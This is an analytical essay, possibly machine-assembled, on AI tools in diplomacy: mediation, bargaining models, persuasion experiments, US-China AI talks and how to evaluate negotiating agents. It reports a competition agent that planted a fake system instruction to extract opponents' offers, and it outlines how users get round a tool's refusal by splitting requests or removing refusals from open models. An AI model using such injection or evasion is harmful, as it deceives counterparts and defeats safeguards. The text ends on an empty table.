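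The founders of ComplexChaos, the start-up that co-led the pilot, wrote that article. They do not say how many negotiators took part, how they measured empathy, or what they compared the coordination time with. Apparently, no group prepared without AI. The pilot also brought together countries seeking common priorities, so even a rigorous version would mostly show whether AI helps allies prepare. Such help could still be valuable to a small delegation, since a common position gives it more weight in a large conference.

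### Mediators and aid organisations

The United Nations' digital consultations in Libya remain the best-documented use of AI by a mediator. The platform ran on ordinary mobile phones and supported local dialects, according to Vaswani, so it reached people conventional consultations would probably have missed. Mediators can also use AI to prepare, with the same benefits as any delegation, but they have more to lose from a mistake. If one side suspects that the software favours the other, that side may stop trusting the mediator too.

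Dialogue Action's *AI & Peacebuilding* (2025), based on a consultation with mediators, officials and technology companies, suggests a use that looks less risky, which is a database of past negotiations that both sides could search. Negotiators have been trying to settle the Cyprus dispute for some 60 years, and the records are now so unwieldy that myths can develop about what the sides once agreed. A shared database would settle some of the arguments about this. Nobody would have to predict what either side wants, though the two sides would have to agree on which minutes are accurate.

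Human mediators sometimes help talks along by withholding information or telling only part of the truth, and people accept this. The consultation suggested that they may be less willing to accept it from an AI mediator. Yet the mediator that Hörner and colleagues modelled prevents wars by not telling a strong side that its opponent is weak. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on what the software may withhold.

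Humanitarian negotiators want help with long files but not with strategy, and they fear leaks and unreliable internet connections. Aid organisations also have reason to be cautious because an armed group might start treating their negotiators as spies if it learned that its conversations were going to a foreign company's servers. Staff from UNICEF and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies belong to a group in Geneva that is exploring wider uses of tools like the one in Bonn.

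Forecasting may be easier to adopt because it can use data that organisations already collect. The World Bank uses AI to predict how many refugees will cross into Uganda from South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Aid agencies could use these forecasts to ask for land, schools and clinics before people arrive.

### Unofficial dialogues

Governments in conflict sometimes let academics, retired officials or community leaders meet when official talks are impossible. Nobody at these meetings can bind a government, so a new tool that failed there would do less harm than in official talks.

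Dialogue Action held roundtables at the Alan Turing Institute in London and at Stanford, as part of a consultation supported by Regent's Park College, Oxford. Participants came from the UN's mediation unit, the British and German foreign ministries, the State Department, OpenAI and Microsoft, among others. They worried most that people would focus on the technology and neglect relationships. When two enemies explain their views to each other, each learns something about the other person as well as the position. Software that interviews them separately and merges the answers might produce the same list of shared concerns without that encounter.

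They also worried that if a tool produces a text in an afternoon that would have taken months to negotiate, leaders may not have had time to persuade their supporters. The draft then fails, which makes the next attempt harder. George Mitchell, who chaired the Northern Ireland talks, described them as 700 days of failure and one day of success.

This is the judgement of experienced people, and nobody has tested it. Mitchell's remark does not show that all 700 days were necessary. The views of the British volunteers who used the Habermas Machine moved closer together without the volunteers ever speaking to one another, but they had not been at war with one another. A sensible compromise would be to use software for summaries and drafts between meetings and keep the meetings as they are.

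Dialogue Action also suggests that building a tool together could help opponents trust each other. The two sides might design a forecasting system whose data both can fully access, or ask several models trained on different sources the same question and discuss why the answers differ. Even if the forecasts were mediocre, each side would learn which facts the other doubts.

### Secrecy and foreign models

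The information that would make these tools most useful is also the most dangerous to enter into them. Slunkin's platform would combine data from embassies, archives and analysts, so it could answer questions that Balakrishnan's database cannot. But a spy who broke into it would get all of that data at once. A ministry could keep a separate system for each negotiation, but it would then miss connections between them.

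Running a model on its own computers protects a ministry from a foreign company's employees and from a sudden loss of service. Losing service is a real danger for anyone who depends on American technology. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Washington moved in November 2026 to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. A state in a dispute with the United States has to consider whether it could lose access to its AI tools too. Balakrishnan also thinks AI companies are in effect subsidising their prices, so a ministry that relies on them could face much higher bills later.

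Russia wants its own models. Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, estimated that Russian models are perhaps six to twelve months behind the leading ones, and claimed that they understand local culture better. Even if the gap is larger, it is only a limited handicap for diplomats, because models from a year ago could already summarise files and compare drafts, and newer ones still cannot reliably predict how a rival government will answer. Most small states cannot train a competitive model, but they can download an openly available one.

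This does not remove bias, because every model learns from texts that somebody else wrote. A government can also try to influence a model it does not own. Slunkin cites tests by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. In those tests, ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network 33% of the time. A delegation still needs somebody on its staff who knows the subject well enough to notice bias and false claims.

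### Who answers for a mistake

Balakrishnan told his audience that people in authority can delegate work but not accountability. A minister still has to explain a bad clause to parliament, a UN envoy has to answer to both parties, and an aid worker has to answer to colleagues who may be in danger.

Opaque software makes such explanations harder. Digital Watch reports that at the Belfer Center's February session, Robyn Scott of Apolitical thought people could work around the problem, but Charlie Posniak did not. Nandita Balakrishnan, the former analyst, wanted officials to treat an AI answer as one piece of evidence that a person has to explain. This seems workable for a summary, which staff can compare with the original. It is harder when the answer is advice to reject an offer, because nobody will see what would have happened if the offer had been accepted.

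Accountability also depends on people who can spot a bad answer. Junior diplomats have traditionally learned partly by writing country briefs and speeches, the tasks Singapore's tool takes over. Vaswani worries that without this practice they will not develop the judgement that no algorithm can supply. If she is right, a ministry could save time for ten years and then find that its senior staff cannot tell when the software is wrong.

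### Pilots that nobody evaluates

Public servants have adopted AI faster than their organisations have prepared for it. In a 2025 survey of about 5,000 public servants in 26 countries, 76% said they used generative AI (Apolitical, 2026). Among leaders, 70% said their organisations were running AI pilots or planned to within a year, but only 41% had a plan for buying AI systems and 36% were preparing their data.

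At the February session, Scott also said that only 26% understood their own country's ethical frameworks. The published finding covers only the people who design and deliver AI systems in government, 26% of whom said they were familiar with frameworks for ethical AI.

The people surveyed were public servants in general, not diplomats. They answered through a free tool on an AI training site, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. A second survey, published by ITIF (2026), questioned 3,335 public servants in ten countries. It also found that over 70% used AI, but only 18% said governments were using it effectively. Google sponsored that survey, and its charity, Google.org, supports the site that ran the first one.

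Scott also complained of "pilotitis", the habit of starting trials without evaluating them properly. Part of the problem in diplomacy is that a proper evaluation needs more people than a ministry has. In the 2026 experiment by Ma and colleagues, AI raised preparation scores by 3.65 points out of 100. If diplomats' scores varied as much as the participants' did, a ministry would need roughly 250 people with AI and 250 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Most negotiating teams could not supply a tenth of that number.

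A small ministry could learn more by having each diplomat prepare several old cases, half of them with AI, and asking colleagues to mark the results without knowing which used AI. Comparing each diplomat's work with and without AI removes much of the variation between people. Several ministries could also pool their results, which would suit the nine countries that met in Bonn.

### What rivals could agree in calm times

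These obstacles are greatest when two rivals would have to use the same tool. The United States and China have found it difficult even to talk about AI. In 2024 American officials went to Switzerland to try to set up an emergency channel, but the Chinese delegation dismissed their fears as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was then the US national security adviser, says China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Still, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

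In September 2026 the United States and China went further, with the AI dialogue and the incident channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that the two countries need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

An investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the channel's users need to know what counts as an incident and who will answer a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

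Suppose an American company's AI agent did shut down a Chinese hospital. Washington would say it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. Washington would be more convincing if it told Beijing how to stop the agent, for example by listing the servers the agent was using and the passwords it had stolen. A government that wanted the attack to continue would be reluctant to share these details. Sharing them might also reveal how American systems work, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

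The two governments could agree now on a form for such messages, with fixed fields for the time, the systems affected and whether the agent is still running. They could add approved translations of terms such as "unauthorised" and "contained", then test translation software on invented incidents during drills. Neither government would reveal its reservation point by doing this, and both would gain experience of relying on the same software. They could write rules for how an AI mediator handles secrets later.

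The dialogue could include this work, although Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists its subjects as the risks and benefits of AI, without explicitly including negotiating tools. The dialogue began within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so economic officials have led it. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. Officials who can agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities could use some of the same methods to test an AI translator or mediator for bias.

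Events since September suggest that progress will be slow. Bessent announced the November understanding on military AI, but China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI and no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Washington had not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The new American restrictions on remote access to chips came in the same week as Trump's meeting with Xi. As long as the dialogue remains part of the trade talks, a dispute over chips could interrupt it, as export controls derailed the 2024 meeting.

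## Whether the tools raise joint gains or strengthen coercion

A government can use the same AI system to capture surplus, as Kirill Dmitriev suggested doing for Russia, or to look for joint gains. Which use governments pay for depends partly on how much each is worth to them, and a simple calculation suggests that mutually beneficial tools start at a disadvantage.

### What a tool is worth to its buyer

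In the example of two states disputing a prize, A's threat point is 0.50 and B's is 0.25, so the Nash bargaining solution gives A 0.625 and B 0.375. Suppose A can buy either of two programs. A settlement finder would identify trades that raise the total value of a peaceful deal from 1 to 1.10. An attack planner would raise A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.7.

The settlement finder leaves both threat points unchanged and raises the surplus from 0.25 to 0.35. Each side gets its threat point plus half the surplus, so each gains 0.05. The attack planner raises A's threat point to 0.60 and lowers B's to 0.15. The surplus stays at 0.25, because improving A's odds does not make war less destructive. A gains 0.10 without fighting, and B loses 0.10.

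| Who has what | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| Settlement finder | 0.675 | 0.425 | 1.10 |
| Attack planner, A only | 0.725 | 0.275 | 1.00 |
| Attack planner, both sides | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.00 |

If each program costs 0.07, A will buy the attack planner but not the settlement finder, although only the settlement finder creates any value. B faces the same choice. Each side gains 0.10 from an attack planner whether or not the other has one, so both buy it, their advantages cancel, and each ends up 0.07 poorer.

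This gives charities and public agencies a stronger reason to fund settlement tools than the slowness of foreign ministries does. Half the benefit goes to the other side, so a government acting alone will spend too little on them. A and B could split the price, paying 0.035 each for a gain of 0.05, but they would have to agree to do so without the tool's help. The comparison assumes an even split of the surplus. If A could keep all the extra value from the settlement finder, the two programs would be worth the same to A.

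Information about the other side can prevent a war or merely benefit the side that has it. In the earlier example of private information, A thought it 80% likely that war would cost B a lot, so it demanded 0.75 instead of the safe 0.65 and accepted a one-in-five chance of war. A simulator that correctly estimated B's cost would remove that risk. A's average payoff would rise from 0.70 to 0.73, and B's would not change.

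Now suppose A had thought there was only a 50% chance that B's cost was high. It would have demanded 0.65, which carried no risk of war. With the simulator, it would demand 0.75 whenever B's cost was high, so A would gain 0.05 on average and B would lose the same amount. Nobody could tell from the software alone which of these effects it would have, because that depends on what A would have done without it.

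### Misreporting to a settlement tool

Even a tool that searches for joint gains can change each side's share. In the border and port example, A honestly assigns 50 points to the border, 20 to the port and 30 to sanctions, while B assigns them 20, 50 and 30. Adjusted Winner then awards each side 65 points.

Suppose A learns B's points and reports 25, 45 and 30 instead. A still wins the border, because 25 beats B's 20, and B still wins the port. But A now appears to trail B by 25 points to 50, so the procedure gives A eleven-twelfths of what it wants on sanctions. Each side ends up with 52.5 points by the reported figures, but A has 77.5 by its real priorities. The total is still 130, but A has taken 12.5 points from B, and B sees an even result that gives it more than half of what it wanted.

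A can do this safely only if it knows B's points. If A guessed badly and reported 15, 55 and 30, it would win most of the port but lose the border and sanctions, and end up with about 19 of its own points. Without good information, honest reporting is safer. Forethought hopes that parties will rarely be able to tell when lying to a mediator would benefit them, but a simulator that estimates the other side's priorities would make that easier to tell.

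If the governments had spied on each other, and each expected the other to report honestly, B would report 45, 25 and 30. The procedure would then give B the border and A the port, the opposite of what each wants. They would split sanctions and finish with 35 points each, a total of 70 instead of 130. They could fix this by swapping the port for the border, but whoever proposed the swap would reveal that it had lied.

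### Stronger agents against weaker ones

An AI delegate might also win a larger share simply by bargaining better. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had AI agents trade their belongings on their behalf, without consulting them during the bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four versions of the market that ran at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

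People with Opus got better terms. Among items that sold in at least two versions, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each in the mixed markets. These extra deals may have created value, since both sides usually gain from a voluntary trade, but some may be deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made, because the agents were competing for a limited stock of goods.

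The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint, and Opus users rated theirs at 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing both results, 17 preferred the Opus one and 11 preferred the Haiku one. If they had chosen at random, at least 17 would have picked Opus about one time in six.

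Telling an agent to bargain hard made no reliable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they started with higher asking prices. In the board game Diplomacy, however, new instructions raised a model's win rate from three games in ten to nine in ten. So a ministry can't assume that its choice of model always matters more than its instructions.

This is weak evidence about how states would bargain. The participants were colleagues, some of whom asked their agents to be nice, and no one could make threats. The company that made both models also charges more for the stronger one, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The finding about perception seems more likely to apply to states than the finding about prices, because a government negotiates each treaty only once and has even less to compare its result with than the participants did.

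### Persuasion

A government can also improve its position by changing what people on the other side believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well AI does this. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 typed conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

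The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics together, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than that. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7.

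AI's advantage came from how much text it could produce. It wrote replies of almost 300 words within a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

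This kind of advantage depends on sending a lot of text quickly, so a diplomat speaking across a table is fairly safe from it. Diplomats also have instructions, and colleagues who check claims. The people in the experiments were online volunteers with little to lose by changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced negotiators might have done better than the persuaders they tested.

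Voters and members of parliament look more exposed. If a campaign by A made B's public less willing to bear a war, and so raised B's cost of fighting from 0.15 to 0.25, the Nash solution would move 0.05 from B to A. But B's government could also use AI to explain a good settlement to sceptical voters. In either case, AI persuasion could swing a ratification vote next week more easily than it could keep a treaty popular, because its effect seems to fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become undetectable.

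### How rivals react

In the cases so far, either each side's military strength was fixed, or one side bought a tool and the other adjusted its demands. But governments also decide how much to arm, partly based on what they expect to happen if a dispute breaks out. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can make peace talks backfire.

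In one model, two states dispute a prize, and each first decides in secret whether to arm. Arming is costly and makes a state likely to beat an unarmed opponent, but if both have armed, neither will back down and they fight. Direct talks, in which the states tell each other how strong they are, let some pairs of armed states settle peacefully. That makes arming less dangerous, so more states arm.

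Suppose, for example, that an armed state beats an unarmed one 90% of the time, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and arming costs 0.16. In the model, the probability of arming then rises until an armed state has a 60% chance of ending up in a war. Without talks, this happens when each state arms with probability 60%. If talks settle one in ten encounters between armed states, the probability of arming rises to about 67%, and war breaks out in 40% of disputes instead of 36%.

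| Type of talks | Chance that each state arms | Chance of war | Average result for each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% | 0.368 |
| Direct | 67% | 40% | 0.353 |
| Confidential mediation | 55% | 27% | 0.385 |

In the model by Hörner and colleagues, a mediator does better by keeping secrets. It sometimes proposes an even split between an armed state and an unarmed one, so unarmed states do better than they would in direct talks, while armed states get no more than they could by fighting. This makes arming less attractive, even though the mediator is only trying to settle the current dispute.

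The conditions are demanding. When both states claim to be armed, the mediator usually has to abandon the talks, even though war will follow, because otherwise weak states would bluff. In the example, the mediator walks away 11 times out of 12. Meirowitz and colleagues argue that experienced mediators do understand the value of being able to quit.

The main result also requires arming costs in a middle range, which in this example is only about 0.15 to 0.17. Nobody has tested the model on real disputes. The paper does cite research suggesting a similar effect, in which the prospect of humanitarian intervention has emboldened weak groups to start conflicts. If the model is roughly right, tools that help rivals talk frankly about their strength, such as better translation or a shared forecast of a war, could have worse long-run effects than a mediator that keeps what it learns to itself.

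A rival may also react to a tool before it is finished. In the version of the prize example where the prize pays out every year, suppose an attack planner will raise A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7 next year. B can expect 3.85 from fighting now but at most about 3.57 from waiting, even if A hands over this year's entire prize. So B attacks, and a tool that seemed worth 0.10 to A causes a war.

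Patell and Guest point out that rivals may not distinguish a company's tool from a government's. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as part of American state power after its program AlphaGo mastered the board game go. A foreign ministry could see a negotiating system sold by an American company the same way.

### Deals at somebody else's expense

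A tool can create joint gains for the negotiating parties and still leave the world worse off. Dafoe and colleagues give the examples of bidders who rig an auction and criminals who use online reputation systems to find trustworthy partners. Greater unity within one country can also threaten its rivals.

Suppose two countries mine all of the world's supply of a metal, which costs them $6 a kilo to produce and sells for $10. They sell 100 million kilos a year and make a combined profit of $400 million. An AI mediator proposes that both cut output by a fifth, which raises the price to $14 and their profit to $640 million. Buyers lose more than the two countries gain, because they pay an extra $320 million for the metal they still get and go without the rest. The deal would still score very well on a measure that counts only the two countries' gains.

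States have made far worse bargains of this kind without software. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that divided much of eastern Europe between them. The protocol assigned Finland to the Soviet sphere, and the Soviet Union invaded three months later.

Dafoe and colleagues warn that many cooperative skills are equally useful for coercion. Understanding what a government needs helps a negotiator make a good offer or find a weak point. The ability to make binding promises also makes threats credible. Completely separating cooperative skills from coercive ones may not be desirable, since cooperation often relies on punishment. A contract works because each side agrees that a court can penalise it for breaking its word.

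Forethought similarly worries that the coordination technology it proposes could help companies collude or help a small group plan a coup. Ten officers might each be willing to join a plot if six others would, but none dares to ask because asking the wrong colleague would mean prison. A confidential matching system could tell them that enough were willing. Forethought also fears that automated agreements will weaken the social pressures that now reward decent behavior.

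It still argues for going ahead, because the benefits of fewer wars and better-run institutions are very large, and because the world will need some of these tools to get through the arrival of powerful AI safely. For example, competing AI developers may be unable to slow down unless they can make a deal. The tools could also help the rest of society organise against plotters and cartels. It also predicts that companies will build some of them in any case, with less attention to the dangers. It supports only carefully chosen versions, which it calls "defense-favoured", and says it is not yet clear which those are.

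The claim that the public will benefit more than the plotters is plausible but unproven. Large groups have more to gain from easier communication, because ten people form 45 pairs while a thousand form almost half a million. But a small group's main problem is trust, which confidential tools address directly. In the arming model, a mediator between armed states prevents wars by keeping secrets, but Forethought considers confidential tools especially open to abuse. Outsiders would have trouble telling a confidential peace negotiation from a conspiracy.

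### What equal access would change

An audience member at the Belfer Center's February session asked how AI would affect the balance of power if one state had much better data than the others. Michael McQuade, who runs the programme responsible for the Center's negotiation project, replied that he expected AI to change power structures, according to the transcript published by Digital Watch. He said the team thinks a lot about where tools will provide "competitive leverage" and which ones people should actively spread, but he did not say which tools belonged in which group.

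Gabriela Ramos had said that before using a negotiating tool, she would want to know that its builders had not designed it just to "beat the person in front of me", because the aim is to open a space for human understanding. She and McQuade differ partly because McQuade was including hostile negotiations, while Ramos was drawing on her experience of building consensus at UNESCO. But Ramos also said that she would have liked to know what motivated the delegate who was blocking a text, though she noted the risk to privacy. A chair can use that knowledge to offer the delegate something worth taking home or to isolate him.

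Dafoe and colleagues give the most optimistic answer to the question about unequal access. They hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. Gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, as they do when two chess players both take lessons, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They say this holds best for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying anything, but argue that even with nuclear weapons, leaders have become more careful with one another.

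The attack planner fits their account, since the original split returns once both sides have a planner, though both have paid for one. Anthropic's market offers weak evidence of the same effect. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both sides used Opus, though these averages may not cover the same items.

Other advantages do not cancel when both sides have the tools. When both governments in the points example misreported, they lost a combined 60 points. When both countries in the pipeline dispute installed automatic commitment devices, the pipeline exploded. Equal access protects each side from exploitation by the other only if the tools do no more than change each side's chances of prevailing. It does not protect the buyers of the metal, who are worse off when both mining countries have a good mediator.

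Equal access also requires more than selling every state the same negotiating software, because a ministry with good archives and trained staff would get more from it than one without them. The Belfer Center's *AI and Geopolitics* summarises a study group in which Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, similarly argued that military competitions often go to the state that makes best use of a technology, even if another state invented it. Britain built the first aircraft carrier, but the United States used carriers to far greater effect in the Pacific war.

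Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a contest rely on the same few AI systems, the companies that control those systems gain influence over the result, for example by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Even if two governments have identical access, a model could draft a strong case for one side's claim and decline to help with the other's. Fear of depending on foreign models is also leading many states in the Global South to build their own data centres, according to the Belfer Center summary.

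## Design choices and tests that favour joint gains

People who build negotiating tools can decide whom a tool serves, what it maximises, who gets it first, where it runs and what it refuses to do. They cannot remove a government's incentive to buy a tool that plans attacks instead of one that finds settlements. Most of these design choices have some drawback for the buyer, and a determined user can get around all of them.

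### Serving one side or all sides

A settlement finder that serves only one government has to guess the other's priorities, so it will miss trades that a shared one would find. But a shared tool needs the other government's consent, and both governments have to trust it with information they would rather keep secret.

A user can defeat a shared tool by lying to it, as A did when it learned B's points and misreported its own. The software could require both sides to submit their points before either sees a proposal, and limit later revisions. These rules would not stop a government that had already learned the other's priorities through a spy or a private simulator.

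Two delegations could also ask to read the rules an AI mediator follows before accepting it. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, built an AI facilitator for groups of three that works from 53 written rules and cites the ones it applied to each decision. They warn that facilitators could steer a group's choices and argue that a readable rulebook lets people audit the system. However, the rules a language model cites may not be what produced its decision.

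One-sided help does not always hurt the other players. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Players held coloured chips with private values and took turns proposing swaps. Everyone played three games with the same AI model, which gave a different kind of help in each. An *adviser* recommended a move that the player could change, a *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted, and a *delegate* moved for the player, who could not veto the move. Players could also act without the AI.

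In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI realised 53.7% of the possible surplus. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, while the adviser added 0.6 and the coach 2.6. Zhu and colleagues describe the delegate's gain as significant in their summary, but it was not significant after they corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). Despite the adviser's smaller gain, 44% of players said they would use it next time, while 19% chose the delegate.

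Zhu and colleagues think people weaken the AI's proposals when they can edit them. Players with the adviser changed 29% of its suggested offers, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. But editing cannot fully explain the delegate's advantage, because accepted offers made with AI help created almost as much value with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). The gap was larger for offers people made unaided, which created 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. Players may have learned from the delegates' offers, or the better players may have chosen to play alone when the alternative was a delegate. Time pressure also favoured the delegate, since each turn lasted a minute and the model took more than ten seconds to answer.

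Players who never used the delegate for an offer finished with 21.6% more than people in the earlier experiment, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16 after correction). This is mild evidence that people can use delegates without exploiting those who don't. But players did not know who was using AI, and the researchers did not measure how evenly each group split its gains.

Foreign ministers are unlikely to accept an AI delegate whose moves they can't veto. Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which the AI's move takes effect unless the user stops it within a set time. A ministry might let offers on a border crossing's opening hours go out after a day if no official objects, but require a signature for any offer about territory. If officials felt they had to check every offer, the window would save them little work.

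### What the tool maximises

In the earlier case, A does not know whether war would cost B 0.15 or 0.05, and thinks the higher cost 80% likely. Software that maximises A's own payoff recommends demanding 0.75, which carries a one-in-five risk of war. Software that maximises the Nash product, averaged over the two possibilities, recommends demanding 0.615, which B accepts at either cost.

The second tool prevents the war, but A's average payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.615. B gains 0.115 on average, which is the 0.085 A loses plus the 0.03 saved by avoiding the war. A government is unlikely to choose that setting for a private tool. It might accept a softer rule, such as maximising its own payoff without any risk of war. The tool would then recommend 0.65, which lowers A's average payoff by only 0.05.

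The Nash product suits a shared tool better, but users can manipulate it through their threat points. In the original example, where B's cost is known, A could claim that fighting was worth 0.60 to it instead of 0.50, and the Nash solution would then give A 0.675 instead of 0.625. Taking both threat points from a jointly accepted model would make such exaggeration harder, but it would not discourage A from buying the attack planner, which raises A's real threat point.

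### Release and hosting

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that AI agents differ widely in negotiating skill. A developer that sells its best agent to one government first therefore gives that government an advantage. Releasing the agent to every party to a dispute on the same day would remove this head start, but the developer would lose the premium for exclusive access, and everyone would have to wait for the slowest ministry to finish its security checks. One government could still get ahead by adding its own secret files or buying more computing power.

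Releasing a tool to all sides at once is a sensible rule for translation or settlement search. It could be disastrous for automatic commitment devices, because the pipeline in the earlier example exploded when both countries had such a device.

The choice of host matters most for a mediator. If A's government runs the mediator, A's intelligence service could read B's private interviews, and A could switch it off if talks went badly, so B would tell the mediator very little. A neutral institute, as IIASA was for the acid-rain talks, removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it may have less money than a government for computers and security, and it would hold several countries' secrets in one place.

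A hostile government could hack the institute or recruit one of its engineers. The institute might also depend on a model from an American or Chinese company. To detect unannounced changes, each party could keep a digital fingerprint of the model file and its instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters either. Pozniak and Sania point out that one good test is not enough when developers keep updating their models, so the parties would need to agree on each update and repeat their tests.

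### Refusing to plan threats

A bargaining tool needs to be able to discuss what happens if talks fail, because a ministry needs that estimate to find its reservation point. The tool could estimate both sides' threat points and help country A improve its own, for instance by finding another buyer for its gas. But it could decline to suggest ways of making failure worse for country B, such as by listing the hospitals that depend on the pipeline.

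The drawback of this rule is that threats also deter attacks, and a weak state may need help planning a believable response to a stronger state. Governments might also prefer a competitor's model that helps with everything.

A user could also get around the refusal by splitting the request into harmless questions about B's gas imports, storage and hospitals, then writing the threat without help. Another could take an openly available model and train the refusals out of it. The rule would probably stop a hurried official more often than a determined ministry. The rule is easier to justify for a mediator that both parties share, since neither could reasonably expect secret help against the other.

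### Why total value is not enough

Builders can only tell whether these choices work if they measure the right things. In the points example, A and B got 65 points each when both reported honestly. When A misreported, A got 77.5 and B got 52.5. Suppose each side would have got 40 points if the talks had failed.

| Measure, using real priorities | Both honest | A misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Total points | 130 | 130 |
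| Share of possible surplus realised | 100% | 100% |
| A's gain over no deal | 25 | 37.5 |
| B's gain over no deal | 25 | 12.5 |
| Product of the gains | 625 | 469 |

A test that measured only total value, or the share of surplus realised, would give the two results the same score even though B's gain has halved. A tester who used the points the governments reported would see 52.5 each and conclude that the misreported deal was perfectly even. The test therefore needs invented cases in which the tester sets the real priorities, because nobody can check them in a live negotiation.

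Agreement rates can also mislead. Suppose 100 test disputes include 70 in which some deal beats no deal for both sides and 30 in which none does. One tool reaches a deal every time, so it scores 100%, but 30 of its deals leave at least one side worse off. Another settles 63 of the 70 and correctly ends the talks in 27 of the 30. Its agreement rate is only 66%, but most governments would be safer with it because only 3 of its deals leave a side worse off. Testers need to include disputes that have no mutually beneficial deal and give tools credit for ending those talks.

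They should also assign points to people outside the talks. In the example of the two mining countries that cut their output, the buyers' losses would then outweigh the sellers' extra profit.

The Cooperative AI Foundation encourages comparison with people working unaided, and Pozniak and Sania would compare people alone, the model alone, and people using the model. All three matter because a model can do well alone without helping the people who use it. In simulations of the chip game, groups of only AI agents realised 59.5% of the possible surplus, more than the human groups, but giving people an adviser built on the same model produced almost no gain.

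Negotiators with similar scores can also behave differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that people and language models achieved similar total surplus with different trading strategies. Specially written statistical agents extracted the most surplus, using aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. Many such proposals might cause a treaty conference to fail.

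### What existing tests score

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led competition that shows how much the choice of measure affects which tool looks best. In the first version of the paper, 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent bargained with every other over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer, and could walk away. The researchers counted about 120,000 negotiations, while MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives more than 180,000 for the published study.

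The researchers scored each agent on the value it claimed, the total value created, the other side's impression of it and the number of turns. An agent called Inject+Voss claimed the most value and would have won if that were the only measure. It sent opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, and promised that it would not see the answers. Its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4%. The overall winner prepared for each negotiation by working out its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and it guarded that analysis from opponents. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for value created, value claimed and opponents' ratings.

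Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals and so earned more points in negotiations over several issues, but they earned fewer points from each deal. Dominant agents earned more from each deal but created less value. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. Many weak states are in that position. Because every agent used the same model, the results are better evidence about the effect of instructions than about which models bargain well.

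| Measure | Vaccaro and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Liu, Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
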